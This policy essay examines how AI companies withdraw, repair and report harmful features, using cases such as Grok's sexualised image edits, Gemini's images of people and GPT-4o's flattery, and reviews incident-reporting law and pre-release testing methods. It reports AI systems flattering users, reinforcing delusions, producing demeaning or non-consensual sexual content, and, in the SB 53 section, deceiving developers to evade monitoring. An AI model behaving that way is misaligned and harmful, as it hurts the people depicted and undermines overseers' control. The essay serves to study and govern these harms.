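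Restricting a feature is easily justified when people use it to make sexual images of others without consent. The user had no right to make the picture, and the woman it shows could never get it back. The harm to her would also outlast a typical user's loss when a feature is paused. A planner who can't draw bike lanes in Google Earth this week can do it next month or use other software.

The loss of good uses still matters, and it grows the longer a restriction lasts. For six months, nobody could use Gemini to draw a doctor, a family or a historical scene with people in it, though most of those requests were unrelated to the fault. Google said that professionals had already used the Earth tool for a range of useful purposes. A narrower limit would preserve more of these uses if it worked, but such limits can easily fail, as Google's topic filter did. It makes sense to start with a wide limit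 and narrow it as test results come in.

Fast withdrawal also gives power to whoever can complain loudest. Meta withdrew its feature one day after a union with famous members appealed, while women on X who weren't famous waited for weeks. An organised group could use the same pressure to remove a feature that merely offends it, such as one that draws same-sex couples. A company can guard against this by asking whether an outsider can reproduce the fault. AFP's reporters did so with Google Earth the day after launch, and anyone could check Meta's default. If critics can't show a harmful output or point to a harmful setting, the company has reason to investigate before it switches anything off.

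Once a company withdraws a feature, outsiders can't test it. The company should keep a working copy and the logs for investigators. Otherwise, the public will have to rely on the company's account of what went wrong.

A pause can also end as soon as the news coverage stops. Popchanovska and colleagues report that CNET told its staff one January that it would stop using AI to write articles, and in February it was reportedly preparing to start again. Companies may launch features less carefully if they can easily withdraw them. A company that expects only three bad days and a short apology has less reason to test a feature properly before launch or to ask people whether they want to be part of it.

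All of this is a reason to decide, when pausing a harmful feature, what has to change before it comes back, but it doesn't justify leaving the feature on.

### What a condition for return should contain

"Stronger guardrails" is not a condition, because nobody outside Google can tell when the company has met it. A defensible one would contain at least the following:

1. A public description of the fault and its cause, including any design choice that led to it.
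2. A test based on the incident and on similar requests, with a pass mark that the company sets before it sees the results.
3. A limit on how many harmless requests the repaired feature may refuse.
4. A rule on consent for pictures of real people, which covers people without accounts and every route to the model.
5. A check by someone who doesn't gain from the feature's return, with the results published.
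6. A staged return, a named person who can switch the feature off again, and a stated number of confirmed cases at which that person must do so.

The pass mark determines how much testing the company needs. If the company promises that fewer than one in 10,000 attempts to undress a real person will succeed, the 3/p rule requires about 30,000 attempts without a success. The testers would need photos of adults who have agreed to this use of their images, and would have to vary the wording of the requests.

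Google came closest to meeting these conditions with Gemini. It explained both faults, improved its tests, kept identifiable people and minors off limits, and brought the feature back in stages. Raghavan had also admitted that he couldn't promise an end to offensive results. A company that can't promise zero failures should say how many it will accept, so the condition needs to include a number.

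For Google Earth, the test should include AFP's requests and many like them, and count how often a planner's request for a park or a solar farm fails. Google could also make the tool draw its additions as a sketch on top of the photograph. A planner could still show people a bike lane, and hardly anyone would mistake a sketched crater for a real one.

The condition has to name enough people to enforce it, because a rule about consent would mean little with as few people checking whether it worked as Grok had. Vergnolle cites internal documents indicating that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. By the end of that year, Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users, or at least 27 million for each member of the team.

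An outside authority can set the condition for resuming a service, as Italy's regulator did in 2023 after a data breach exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and payment information. It ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data and gave the company 20 days to report what it had done. OpenAI fixed several of the problems and resumed the service that spring, while the investigation continued. The order gave the regulator a say in the outcome, but OpenAI's added disclosures could not change what the model had learned. A regulator that wants a fault repaired therefore has to write a condition that covers the fault itself, including any part of it that lies in the model.

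## What developers must report and repair afterwards

Laws that require AI developers to report incidents mostly concern death, injury, catastrophe or breaches of specific legal rights. A developer whose chatbot insults an ethnic group thousands of times may therefore not have to report it. A developer that must report an incident may still owe nothing to the people harmed.

### High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act

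Articles 72 and 73 of the AI Act apply after release to the providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name. High-risk systems are mainly safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems for sensitive uses like hiring, education, credit and policing. A general chatbot or image generator isn't high-risk unless its provider intends it for one of these uses.

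Under Article 72, a provider must collect and analyse data on how its system performs throughout its life, and check that the system still complies with the Act. Under Article 73, a provider must report serious incidents to the authority that supervises the market in the country where they happened. The European Commission's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions guidance on incident reporting* presents this reporting as an early warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns.

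An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the outcomes below. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rules and practices, sets out the main deadlines. These generally run from the day the provider learns of the incident.

| Outcome | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
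| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to someone's health | 15 days |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days |
| Infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights | 15 days, or 2 if the infringement is widespread |

A company that uses the system must report the incident itself if it can't reach the provider within 24 hours, according to *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

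Article 73 also requires a provider to tell the authorities before it investigates by altering the system in a way that could hide the cause of the incident. The provider can still roll the system back quickly if it notifies them first and keeps a copy of the faulty version. Article 20 requires a provider to correct, disable, withdraw or recall a high-risk system that it has reason to think breaks the Act.

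For now, these duties have little practical effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules on high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for sensitive uses, and to August 2, 2028 for safety components of products. It did not postpone Articles 72 and 73, which have formally applied since August 2, 2026. However, the postponed rules include those that define a high-risk system, so it is hard to see which provider the two articles could bind before the new dates. Systems already on the market by those dates are mostly exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly.

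### Does an insult infringe a fundamental right?

The only outcome in the table that could cover harm to dignity is an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights. An offensive answer counts only if somebody has broken an obligation under EU law.

The Racial Equality Directive of 2000 contains one such obligation. It treats harassment as discrimination, and defines it as unwanted conduct related to racial or ethnic origin that violates a person's dignity and creates a hostile or degrading environment. The directive covers areas such as employment, education and access to services. If a chatbot mocked job applicants' ethnic origin while interviewing them, this could plausibly count as harassment, which the provider would have to report. A breach would be harder to show if the chatbot insulted an ethnic group while talking to someone outside it.

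The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced draft guidance on reporting serious incidents. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, which summarises the draft for financial companies, gives discriminatory loan approvals and privacy violations as examples of incidents involving people's rights. Standard Intelligence's *Serious incident reporting*, which is weaker evidence because it is a compliance vendor's guide, mentions hiring tools that discriminate and credit scores that reject whole neighbourhoods. It adds that the interference with people's rights must be significant and large in scale. None of these examples is a demeaning depiction, so a provider that relied on them would probably not think of reporting one.

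Article 55 is more likely to cover chatbots. It applies to the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk. It applies even when nobody uses them in a high-risk system. Their providers must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. Freshfields points out that the draft guidance doesn't deal with this duty. The definition of a serious incident is the same, so an insult still counts only if it breaks a law that protects rights.

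### Sexual images made without consent

Lawmakers have been much more specific about intimate images. Since December 2, 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems, high-risk or not, that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The ban covers systems made for this purpose and systems that predictably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards to prevent them and "to correct observed or reported misuse". A company that ignores complaints may therefore be offering an illegal product. For models that people can download, the only corrections expected under the regulation's preamble are those that are reasonable given how the developer released the model.

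The ban covers only pictures that show intimate parts or sexual activity. If a man asks for a picture of his colleague in a swimsuit, the ban may not cover the result, even if she finds it humiliating. Many of the Grok edits that AI Forensics classed as "minimal attire" could also be exempt.

In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 generally makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, including one made with AI. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' posts have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these removal rules.

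The platform doesn't have to report the image to a regulator, and the developer doesn't have to change the generator that made it. The person shown has to find the image before she can ask for its removal, and she may have to make a new request for an altered copy.

### Large platforms in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks of their services every year, including risks to human dignity and non-discrimination, and to take reasonable steps to reduce them. They must also assess the risks before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on them. Independent auditors check their compliance.

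This duty can cover stereotypes that break no law, so it is broader than the AI Act's reporting rule. But it requires periodic assessments rather than a report on each incident, and it covers a chatbot with its own app only if the Commission designates the service as a large platform or search engine. The European Union's 2026 regulation makes these assessments the starting point for examining AI systems inside large platforms. This helps only if a platform includes its chatbot in the assessment, and X did not include Grok.

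### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to developers of the largest models. As Sidhu and colleagues set out, it defines a "critical safety incident" as any of the following:

1. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury.
2. Harm from a catastrophic risk.
3. Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury.
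4. A model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is roughly a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must arise in certain ways, such as through help with making a biological weapon. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If death or serious injury is imminent, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

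New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, it uses California's definition but gives developers 72 hours to report. An earlier version required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

Suppose a model writes ten million stories in which people from one ethnic group are criminals. If nobody has stolen its weights or lost control of it, no catastrophe has followed, and the model hasn't deceived its developer, neither state would require a report, regardless of the number of stories.

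Raman and colleagues found a similar imbalance in AI policy more broadly, where rules on fairness are less specific than those on safety, security and catastrophic risk.

### NIST's voluntary framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework covers far more of these harms, but nobody has to follow it unless a contract or another law says so. Its main provisions on monitoring and deactivation are these:

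| Provision | What the organisation should do |
|---|---|
| GOVERN 1.7 | Have procedures for phasing out AI systems safely |
| MEASURE 2.4 | Monitor how a system behaves in use |
| MEASURE 2.11 | Evaluate fairness and bias, and document the results |
| MEASURE 3.3 | Let users and affected communities report problems and appeal outcomes |
| MANAGE 2.4 | Be able to replace, disengage or deactivate a system whose performance or outcomes don't fit its intended use, and assign responsibility for doing so |
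| MANAGE 4.1 | Carry out a monitoring plan after release that includes users' feedback, incident response and decommissioning |
| MANAGE 4.3 | Tell affected communities, among others, about incidents and errors, and document the response |

MANAGE 2.4 depends on what the developer intends, so a company that sells an image generator as edgy and uncensored could argue that humiliating pictures fit the intended use.

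### One chatbot under each regime

Suppose a general-purpose chatbot repeatedly tells users that Roma people are born thieves. It runs on one of the most capable models and has its own app, which people use in Europe and the United States. The company confirms 4,000 such answers. Nobody is physically injured, and the answers do not amount to criminal hate speech.

| Regime | Must the company report it? | Must the company correct it? |
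|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | No, because the chatbot isn't high-risk | No |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Only if the answers infringed an EU obligation that protects fundamental rights | Any report must include possible corrective measures |
| AI Act, ban on intimate images | No | No |
| Digital Services Act | No | No, unless the chatbot is part of a very large platform or search engine, which must assess and reduce the risk |
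| Take It Down Act | No | No |
| SB 53 | No | No |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | No | No |
| NIST framework | Voluntary, under MANAGE 4.3 | Voluntary, under MANAGE 2.4 and 4.1 |

Other laws, such as those on consumer protection, might still apply. The company's duties depend much more on where the insults appear than on how many there are. If an employer used the chatbot to interview applicants after December 2027, the insults could count as a serious incident under Article 73. If the chatbot posted the same answers on a large social network, the network would have to deal with the risk.

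### Should developers have to report more?

The case for wider reporting is strongest for harms that are small individually but serious in total. Sidhu and colleagues cite researchers who want companies to report every incident, and others who argue that this would help authorities see such harms. For instance, an authority that received reports from several companies could notice that all their chatbots had started to insult Roma people after training on the same data, while each company would see only its own cases.

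Wider reporting could also include people whom companies overlook. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents were technical failures, and automated monitors may well be worse at recognising insults than at detecting such failures. The Commission's reporting template for general-purpose models focuses narrowly on harm to users, so it could miss harm to a woman whose picture somebody else uploaded.

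One objection is that nobody has a definition of "demeaning" precise enough for a legal duty. Wang and colleagues found 7 demeaning captions in a set under a narrow definition and 613 in the same set under a broad one. A company that chose the broad definition would therefore report almost 90 times as many as an identical rival that chose the narrow one. Sidhu and colleagues add that there is no agreed way to count harm that one model spreads across many people, so the 4,000 answers about Roma people could count as one incident or 4,000.

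Another objection is the workload. If a company's service has 100 million conversations a day and one in 10,000 contains a reportable insult, the company would have to file 10,000 reports a day, or 3.65 million a year. At half an hour per report, reviewing them would take about 1,000 full-time officials. A duty to report that begins when the company learns of a harm also gives the company a reason not to look for harms.

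Companies could also respond by suppressing lawful speech. A developer that has to report every demeaning answer may find it easier to block whole topics, including novels with racist characters, histories of persecution and criticism of religion. The European Union defends the ban on intimate images as a justified and narrow limit on free expression. That ban avoids much of this problem because it depends on whether an identifiable person consented, but there is no comparable test for a stereotype about millions of people.

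In the United States, even a duty to report can violate the right to free speech. California once required social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech and other disputed categories of content. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment, and the state later agreed not to enforce the requirement.

These objections are strong against a duty to report every insult, but weaker against a duty to report periodic totals. A company could publish its definition of a demeaning answer, how many conversations it sampled, how many demeaning answers it confirmed and which groups they concerned. A fixed sample size would stop companies from avoiding reports by not looking for demeaning answers, and giving all companies the same test cases would show whose definition was unusually narrow. For sudden failures like Grok's,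 Sidhu and colleagues propose a short first report that marks each fact as known, estimated or unknown, followed by the details later.

Raman and colleagues likewise prefer duties to gather and share information over fixed rules about outputs, because what is fair depends on how people use a system. They accept that disclosure alone may not change anything. The European Union's 2026 regulation removes one obstacle to gathering the information. It lets companies process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases, but it does not require them to look for those biases.

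### What the people harmed receive

Reporting past harm doesn't repair it, and neither does rolling back the system. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) examines what companies and others did after 1,060 incidents in the AIAAIC repository.

Three researchers read all the entries and found 671 with tangible results, such as a refund, a redesign or an investigation that had consequences. They used a random 200 of these to develop a list of ten types of action, grouped under four goals. GPT-4 Turbo then checked all 1,060 incidents for each type.

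| Goal | Share of incidents | Types of action |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledging the harm | 54% | Statements by those responsible (51.0%), public outcry (9.0%) |
| Establishing responsibility | 47% | Investigations (33.7%), legal action (16.6%) |
| Remedy | 25% | Removal of content or recall of a product (11.4%), penalties such as fines (10.8%), compensation (6.1%) |
| Reform | 20% | Design changes (10.6%), changes in law or policy (7.5%), discontinuing a product or feature (4.4%) |

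The 51.0% includes denials and excuses, so it isn't a rate of apology. After one crash, for example, Tesla released vehicle data to suggest that the driver was at fault. The other figures are approximate too. In a check of 200 incidents, the model's labels for actions matched people's 87% of the time. The repository also relies on public sources, so it would miss a private settlement.

Compensation appeared in only 65 incidents. The researchers' examples mostly involve money or false records, such as $10.5 million for people affected by inaccurate background checks. In the example that comes closest to a harm to dignity, a Milan court ordered Google to pay an entrepreneur €3,800 for search suggestions that had damaged their reputation.

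Xiao and colleagues counted 84 incidents in which affected users started legal action, compared with 44 for advocacy groups and 23 for regulators. These counts contradict their statement that regulators and advocacy groups did so more often than the people directly affected. The counts do support their broader conclusion that affected people had little influence on what happened next. The researchers found almost no evidence that anyone consulted those people about a remedy or a redesign.

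### Apology, explanation, money, correction and a say

Google apologised after its software labelled Jacky Alciné and his friend "gorillas". When a company apologises, it admits that it did something wrong, but it may not reveal what caused the fault. It can also explain a fault without accepting blame for it.

Compensation works best when a particular person has suffered a loss. A woman shown in a sexual image can describe how it harmed her, but €1 million shared among ten million Roma people would be 10 cents each. The company could give the money to Roma organisations instead, though it would then be choosing who represents the group. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from December 9, 2026, covers software and medically recognised psychological harm. But according to its preamble, discrimination or a breach of privacy does not by itself make a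 company liable under the directive.

Correcting the record means dealing with copies of a bad answer and the beliefs it left people with. Under EU data protection law, a person can ask a company to correct false information about them, but this right does not let an ethnic group demand the correction of a stereotype. A developer that still had its logs could write to the users who received the 4,000 answers to say that the claim was false. This would take little effort and might reach a student before she handed in an essay that repeated the claim. The message should go only to those users and repeat the insult no more than necessary.

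The people harmed could also help decide which insults to test for, how severe each one is and whether a withdrawn feature should return. But a small panel can't speak for everyone in a group, and its members may have to read a lot of abuse directed at them. A company that asks for their help should pay them, publish their advice and explain any decision not to follow it.

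## Can checks before release foresee these harms?

A company that catches a demeaning fault before release has nobody to compensate. Whether it could have caught the fault depends on how the failure came about, and failures fall into three groups:

- **Foreseen and overruled.** Somebody warned the company about the harm before release, and it went ahead anyway.
- **Foreseeable but not looked for.** No warning is on record, but similar harm had already happened in public, or a cheap trial would have shown the fault. A trial is cheap if a few people could run it in a few days.
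- **Visible only in mass use.** There was no warning or precedent, and no cheap trial would have worked, because the harm is very rare, develops slowly or depends on how people come to use the product.

### Sorting the cases

| Case | Evidence | Placement |
|---|---|---|
| Google Photos, 2015 | Former employees said too few staff had tried the feature | Foreseeable, but doubtful |
| Twitter's cropping, 2018 | A small test found no bias, and a larger one later did | Foreseeable, but doubtful |
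| Gemini's images of people, 2024 | A request for Nazi-era soldiers revealed the fault | Foreseeable |
| GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025 | Expert testers had doubts | Foreseen and overruled, but disputed |
| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | Changes to its instructions had already caused two failures that year | Foreseeable |
| Grok's sexualised edits, 2025–26 | The United States had already passed a law against such images | Foreseeable at first, and overruled once complaints began |
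| Muse Image, 2026 | Grok's edits had caused a scandal six months earlier | Foreseeable, possibly foreseen |
| Google Earth, 2026 | Reporters made convincing fakes within a day | Foreseeable |
| Delusions and dependence among chatbot users | Harm built up over long private conversations | Visible only in mass use at first, foreseeable now |

It is hard to say whether checks before release would have caught the gorilla error in Google Photos, because Google has not said how often it occurred. If it affected one in 1,000 photos of dark-skinned people, then by the 3/p rule, testing about 3,000 such photos would probably have revealed it. If it affected one in a million, Google would have needed about three million. Jacky Alciné found the label on several pictures of himself and his friend, so the error was probably common for at least some people.

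Twitter tested for racial bias but ran too few trials. Running thousands more would have taken little effort, since it already had the model. But the test compared faces, so it couldn't have revealed previews that focused on women's bodies.

How to classify the GPT-4o case depends on whose account of the testers' doubts is right. If OpenAI's account is right, OpenAI could have foreseen the harm but did not look for it.

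Meta had considered some of the risks of its Instagram feature. The Next Web reports that Meta excluded private accounts and users under 18. No public evidence shows that anyone at the company objected to including all adults with public accounts by default.

A simple trial before release would have been enough to foresee the harm from Google Earth's AI satellite images. *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (Brumfiel, 2026) includes a fake picture made by NPR of fires on and near Kharg Island, the site of an Iranian oil terminal. On launch day, Evan Hill, a visual investigator at the Washington Post, wondered "how or if this idea was red teamed internally", according to WNYC.

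All these placements benefit from hindsight. It is easy to think of asking Gemini for Nazi-era soldiers after seeing the pictures, but before launch that was one of countless possible requests. It is fairer to ask whether someone who knew what the feature was for, and what had gone wrong with similar products, would have listed the request as one to test. Such a list for Gemini would surely have included historical scenes, but a list for Google's image-labelling software might not have included a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer, which the software labelled "gun" in 2020.

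### Six ways to look ahead

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | A description of the feature, its default settings and everyone it affects | A list of risks, with a judgment of how likely and serious each one is | Foreseeable harms, especially those built into the design |
| Consultation | The plan, shown to people who might suffer from it | Objections, overlooked harms and conditions | Foreseeable harms that staff don't recognise |
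| Red teaming | A working system and testers who try to make it misbehave | Examples of failures | Foreseeable harms that the testers think to try |
| Harm-listing tools | A description of the product | Possible harms and similar past incidents | Foreseeable harms, mostly ones with a precedent |
| Replay | Real past conversations and a new model | New answers, and an estimate of how often each harm will occur | Foreseeable harms in existing uses, and some that would otherwise appear only in mass use |
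| Staged release | A growing share of real users | Complaints, ratings and measured rates | Harms of mass use that appear quickly |

A company can still overrule a warning from any of these methods, but the records they leave make it harder for the company to claim later that nobody knew.

### Impact assessment and consultation

An impact assessment can find a harmful default before anyone writes code. For Muse Image, the assessors only had to ask what would happen to a woman with a public account who never opened her settings. But an assessment is only useful if it covers the right product, and X never mentioned Grok in its published risk reports.

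*Governments Need to Increase and Interconnect Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop) argues that accurate impact assessments depend on data connecting the use of AI to its effects. For a new kind of feature, such data can only come from similar products.

Consultation can give assessors information they lack. Meta could have asked the actors' union SAG-AFTRA about its plan before launch. The union objected to the default setting, which it could have judged without a working product.

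Companies don't seem to make much use of research on users when deciding which harms to look for. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI or did closely related work, and few of them used research this way. When the researchers asked whom they were trying to protect, one said teenagers and another said "only consumers" of the company's shopping platform. One participant's company had surveyed users and learned that older people who received a single false alert were unlikely to trust the technology again.

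Experts are an imperfect substitute for the people affected. Another participant worked on an AI therapy product whose makers had consulted psychologists, but the psychologists' standard questionnaires often confused or annoyed users when they came from a chatbot.

### Red teaming finds what it looks for

The instructions red teamers receive affect what they find. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. Some instructions were simply to make the AI behave badly, while others listed and defined the harms to look for in one field.

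The researchers then measured how much the instructions mattered. They rewrote the instructions from each of five real exercises for three types of harm (physical, psychological and loss of autonomy) at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. A language model used each version to write 100 attacks, and software refined these and tried them on five other models. This made 22,500 attacks, and another model judged which ones had succeeded.

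Very broad and very specific instructions both led to more successful attacks than moderately specific ones. Instructions with examples did better than those without, but instructions that defined the harm did worse than those that didn't. Developers need exact definitions to count demeaning answers, but they could let testers explore without a definition first, then apply one when counting what the testers found.

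That advice is tentative. The five sets of instructions differed in several ways at once, so the effect of definitions is hard to isolate. The attackers were models, and human testers may respond differently. None of the three types of harm was representational, so the experiment doesn't show which instructions would uncover the most stereotypes. Feffer and colleagues still have good reason to call risk coverage "a design decision rather than a discovery".

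Fixed tests have the same weakness. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) points out that a benchmark can't show whether its list of harms matches those a system causes after release. It says the missed harms are concentrated in non-English languages and non-Western settings, and compares this to the exclusion of women from medical trials. According to *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, most lists of AI harms also lack evidence about children.

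A more varied group of testers can fill some of these gaps. *Reality Check* (2025) recommends testers who speak many languages and dialects, and describes public red teaming, in which members of the public test a system under controlled conditions.

Even a good red team usually can't tell how common a fault will be, because it chooses requests meant to cause trouble. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which draws on their work at Microsoft, describes social harms like these as "pervasive but difficult to measure".

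### Tools that list possible harms

Language models can suggest harms that a product team hasn't considered. One early tool, AHA!, by Buçinca and colleagues, generated examples of how an AI system's failures might hurt different groups of people. Another, Farsight, by Zijie Wang and colleagues, worked while a developer was writing a prompt for a new application. It found news of similar incidents and suggested how the application might be used, whom it might affect and what harms could result, all of which the developer could edit.

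A newer tool relies more on past incidents. For *RiskLens*, Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) collected 2,034 incidents and 10,443 AI products. When someone describes a product, GPT-4o sorts it by eight features, such as its technology, field and users. A ranking model then picks the five most relevant incidents, and a language model explains how something similar could happen with the new product.

The researchers compared this ranking with a simpler one based on text similarity. GPT-4o rated the RiskLens suggestion more relevant in 86.2% of 246 comparisons. For products from after the training period, the figure was 85.3% of 150 comparisons. But GPT-4o had also supplied the relevance scores used to train the ranking model, so the comparisons partly measured its agreement with itself. One author's judgments matched GPT-4o's in 86% of 50 cases, which is somewhat reassuring.

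Twenty-one people also used RiskLens to assess a product and rated their own risk plans more highly afterwards. The study had no control group, so they might have improved their plans just by spending longer on them.

Tang and colleagues did not check whether the newer products went on to cause the harms that RiskLens suggested. Its warnings may therefore be relevant and useful without being correct predictions. The tool also depends on public records of incidents, so it will tend to miss harms that aren't in them.

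### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tested predictions against what happened later. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method:

1. Take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations and remove information that identifies the users.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the new model write the next answer.
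4. Search the new answers for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.
5. Have another model count the known kinds, and use these rates as the forecast.
6. After release, count again in real conversations and compare.

The replayed requests come from ordinary use, so nobody has to guess what people will ask. The new model is also less likely to behave well just because it recognises a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with nearly 100% of conventional evaluations.

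The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The table covers GPT-5.4 and shows the kinds closest to harms to dignity. "Hate" includes demeaning content about protected groups, while "harassment" covers other abuse of a person or group.

| Answers per 100,000 | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
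|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 7.9 | 12.3 |

All six forecasts were too low. The replay correctly predicted that hate would become more common, but a service giving 100 million answers a day would have produced 39,000 hateful ones a day, compared with the 25,100 forecast. The worst forecast in the table was for emotional reliance, which the replay predicted would fall slightly but which rose to two and a half times its previous rate.

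Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. They did better on large changes, which matter more. Of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay came closer than the no-change assumption on eight. Across three releases, the replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 out of 13 large changes, while OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that have caused trouble before, got seven right.

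Some of the errors may be easy to correct. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the replay had predicted only 55% and 52% of the harassment that followed. Scaling up the GPT-5.4 forecast to correct for a similar shortfall would have given about 68 per 100,000, close to the actual 63.4. This correction wouldn't work for hate, which the replay overestimated for GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues blame most of their largest errors on differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers can reduce.

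The team registered a first set of forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, then improved its method and registered new forecasts in April, after the release. Nobody on the team had looked at the results by then, so they couldn't have adjusted the forecasts to fit.

The method can miss harms to dignity in several ways. The researchers left out conversations with attached files, so a man's request to undress a colleague in an uploaded photo would not be in the sample. A new feature has no past conversations to replay. For example, nobody had ever asked Google Earth for a missile silo. The same model grades the answers before and after release, so any insult it fails to detect is missing from both the forecast and the result.

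OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says the replay can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At 100 million answers a day, a fault slightly rarer than that would appear almost 500 times daily.

Outsiders can make rougher forecasts using public conversations. The researchers also replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and the resulting forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own data.

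### Predictions that nobody has checked

No published study seems to compare predictions of harm to dignity or representation with the incidents that followed. The OpenAI study comes closest, but it compares rates of bad answers and doesn't measure whether anyone was hurt. It also grades one answer at a time, so it can't detect patterns across answers, such as a tendency to make Jewish characters bankers.

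A developer could adapt a replay to find such patterns. It could take a large sample of past requests for stories, have the new model answer them, and compare the characters' jobs across religions, as Le Jeune and colleagues did. It could publish the result before release and repeat the comparison a month later.

Similar checks are possible for the other methods. An impact assessment could list the ten complaints judged most likely, with a probability for each. After a year, anyone could see which of those complaints people had made and which others the list had missed. Until companies do this, claims that consultation or harm-listing tools prevent representational harm rest on plausible reasoning and users' opinions.

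### Staged release

A staged release can reveal faults that no tester thought of, because real users supply the requests. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day and the developer gives a new version to 1% of them. If one conversation in a million goes badly wrong, the chance of at least one such case is 63% on the first day and 95% within three days.

A small trial helps only if somebody notices the harm, and OpenAI's trial of its flattering update didn't measure flattery. Slow harms are even harder to notice, because a one-week rollout stage can't show how three months of conversations affect a lonely person.

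Some companies skip staged release. Malwarebytes' *Online backlash ends in Google rolling back Google Earth AI tool* (2026) reports that Google Earth's image tool was available to everyone on the day it launched. Google could have started with a few hundred planners and a few dozen of the researchers who check satellite pictures. The researchers would probably have found the problem just as fast, without the public being given a tool for making fakes.

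### Unforeseeable harms or powerless warnings?

*Safe beyond sale*, a blog post by Stein and Dunlop (2024) for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argues that many harms from AI "cannot be reliably anticipated" before a model is in use. A system may behave differently in a new setting or when someone connects it to other software, and two AI systems may affect each other in ways nobody planned. Stein and Dunlop therefore want governments to require monitoring after release, as governments do for medicines. Raman and colleagues argue that fairness depends on context, which also suggests that checks before release can miss harms.

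Another view is that people inside companies often see the problem but can't stop the launch. Interviews by Ren and colleagues support this. Eleven participants said that red teaming began only after developers had built the software, when changes are expensive. One said that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that the defending team should win, to avoid trouble later. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers. An engineer at a shopping platform said his company aimed to be "the second least" compliant in AI safety, because regulators would go after the worst.

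These interviews come from a small sample in one country. Some of the clearest examples of pressure also concern technical faults, such as a way to break into a weather-forecasting system, and managers may react differently to a system that insults people.

In most of the famous cases, the harm seems to have been foreseeable. A precedent or a few days of testing would probably have revealed the faults in Gemini, Grok, Muse Image and Google Earth. But this doesn't prove that managers ignored warnings. Doubts from before release are well documented only for GPT-4o, and even those are disputed. In the other cases, perhaps nobody looked for problems, or somebody did and the evidence is still private.

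The list of cases is also biased towards foreseeable harms. A failure becomes famous when people can show it in a screenshot and others can reproduce it. A tester could have produced the same failure before release. Slow or scattered harms rarely make the news, but Stein and Dunlop have most reason to worry about them, since their post is mainly about effects on society. So we can't use the cases to estimate what share of all harms is foreseeable.

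More monitoring would not help if the company can ignore the monitors as it ignored the testers. X kept Grok's photo editing even though everyone could see the results. A person who finds a serious fault needs the authority to delay a launch and to switch off a running feature.

Companies have some reason to listen. In *RealHarm* (2025), a collection of documented failures of language-model products, more than 10% of incidents ended in a complete shutdown, and 87% of the harm to organisations was to their reputation. That incentive works best for scandals, because a company loses little reputation over a stereotype that nobody notices.

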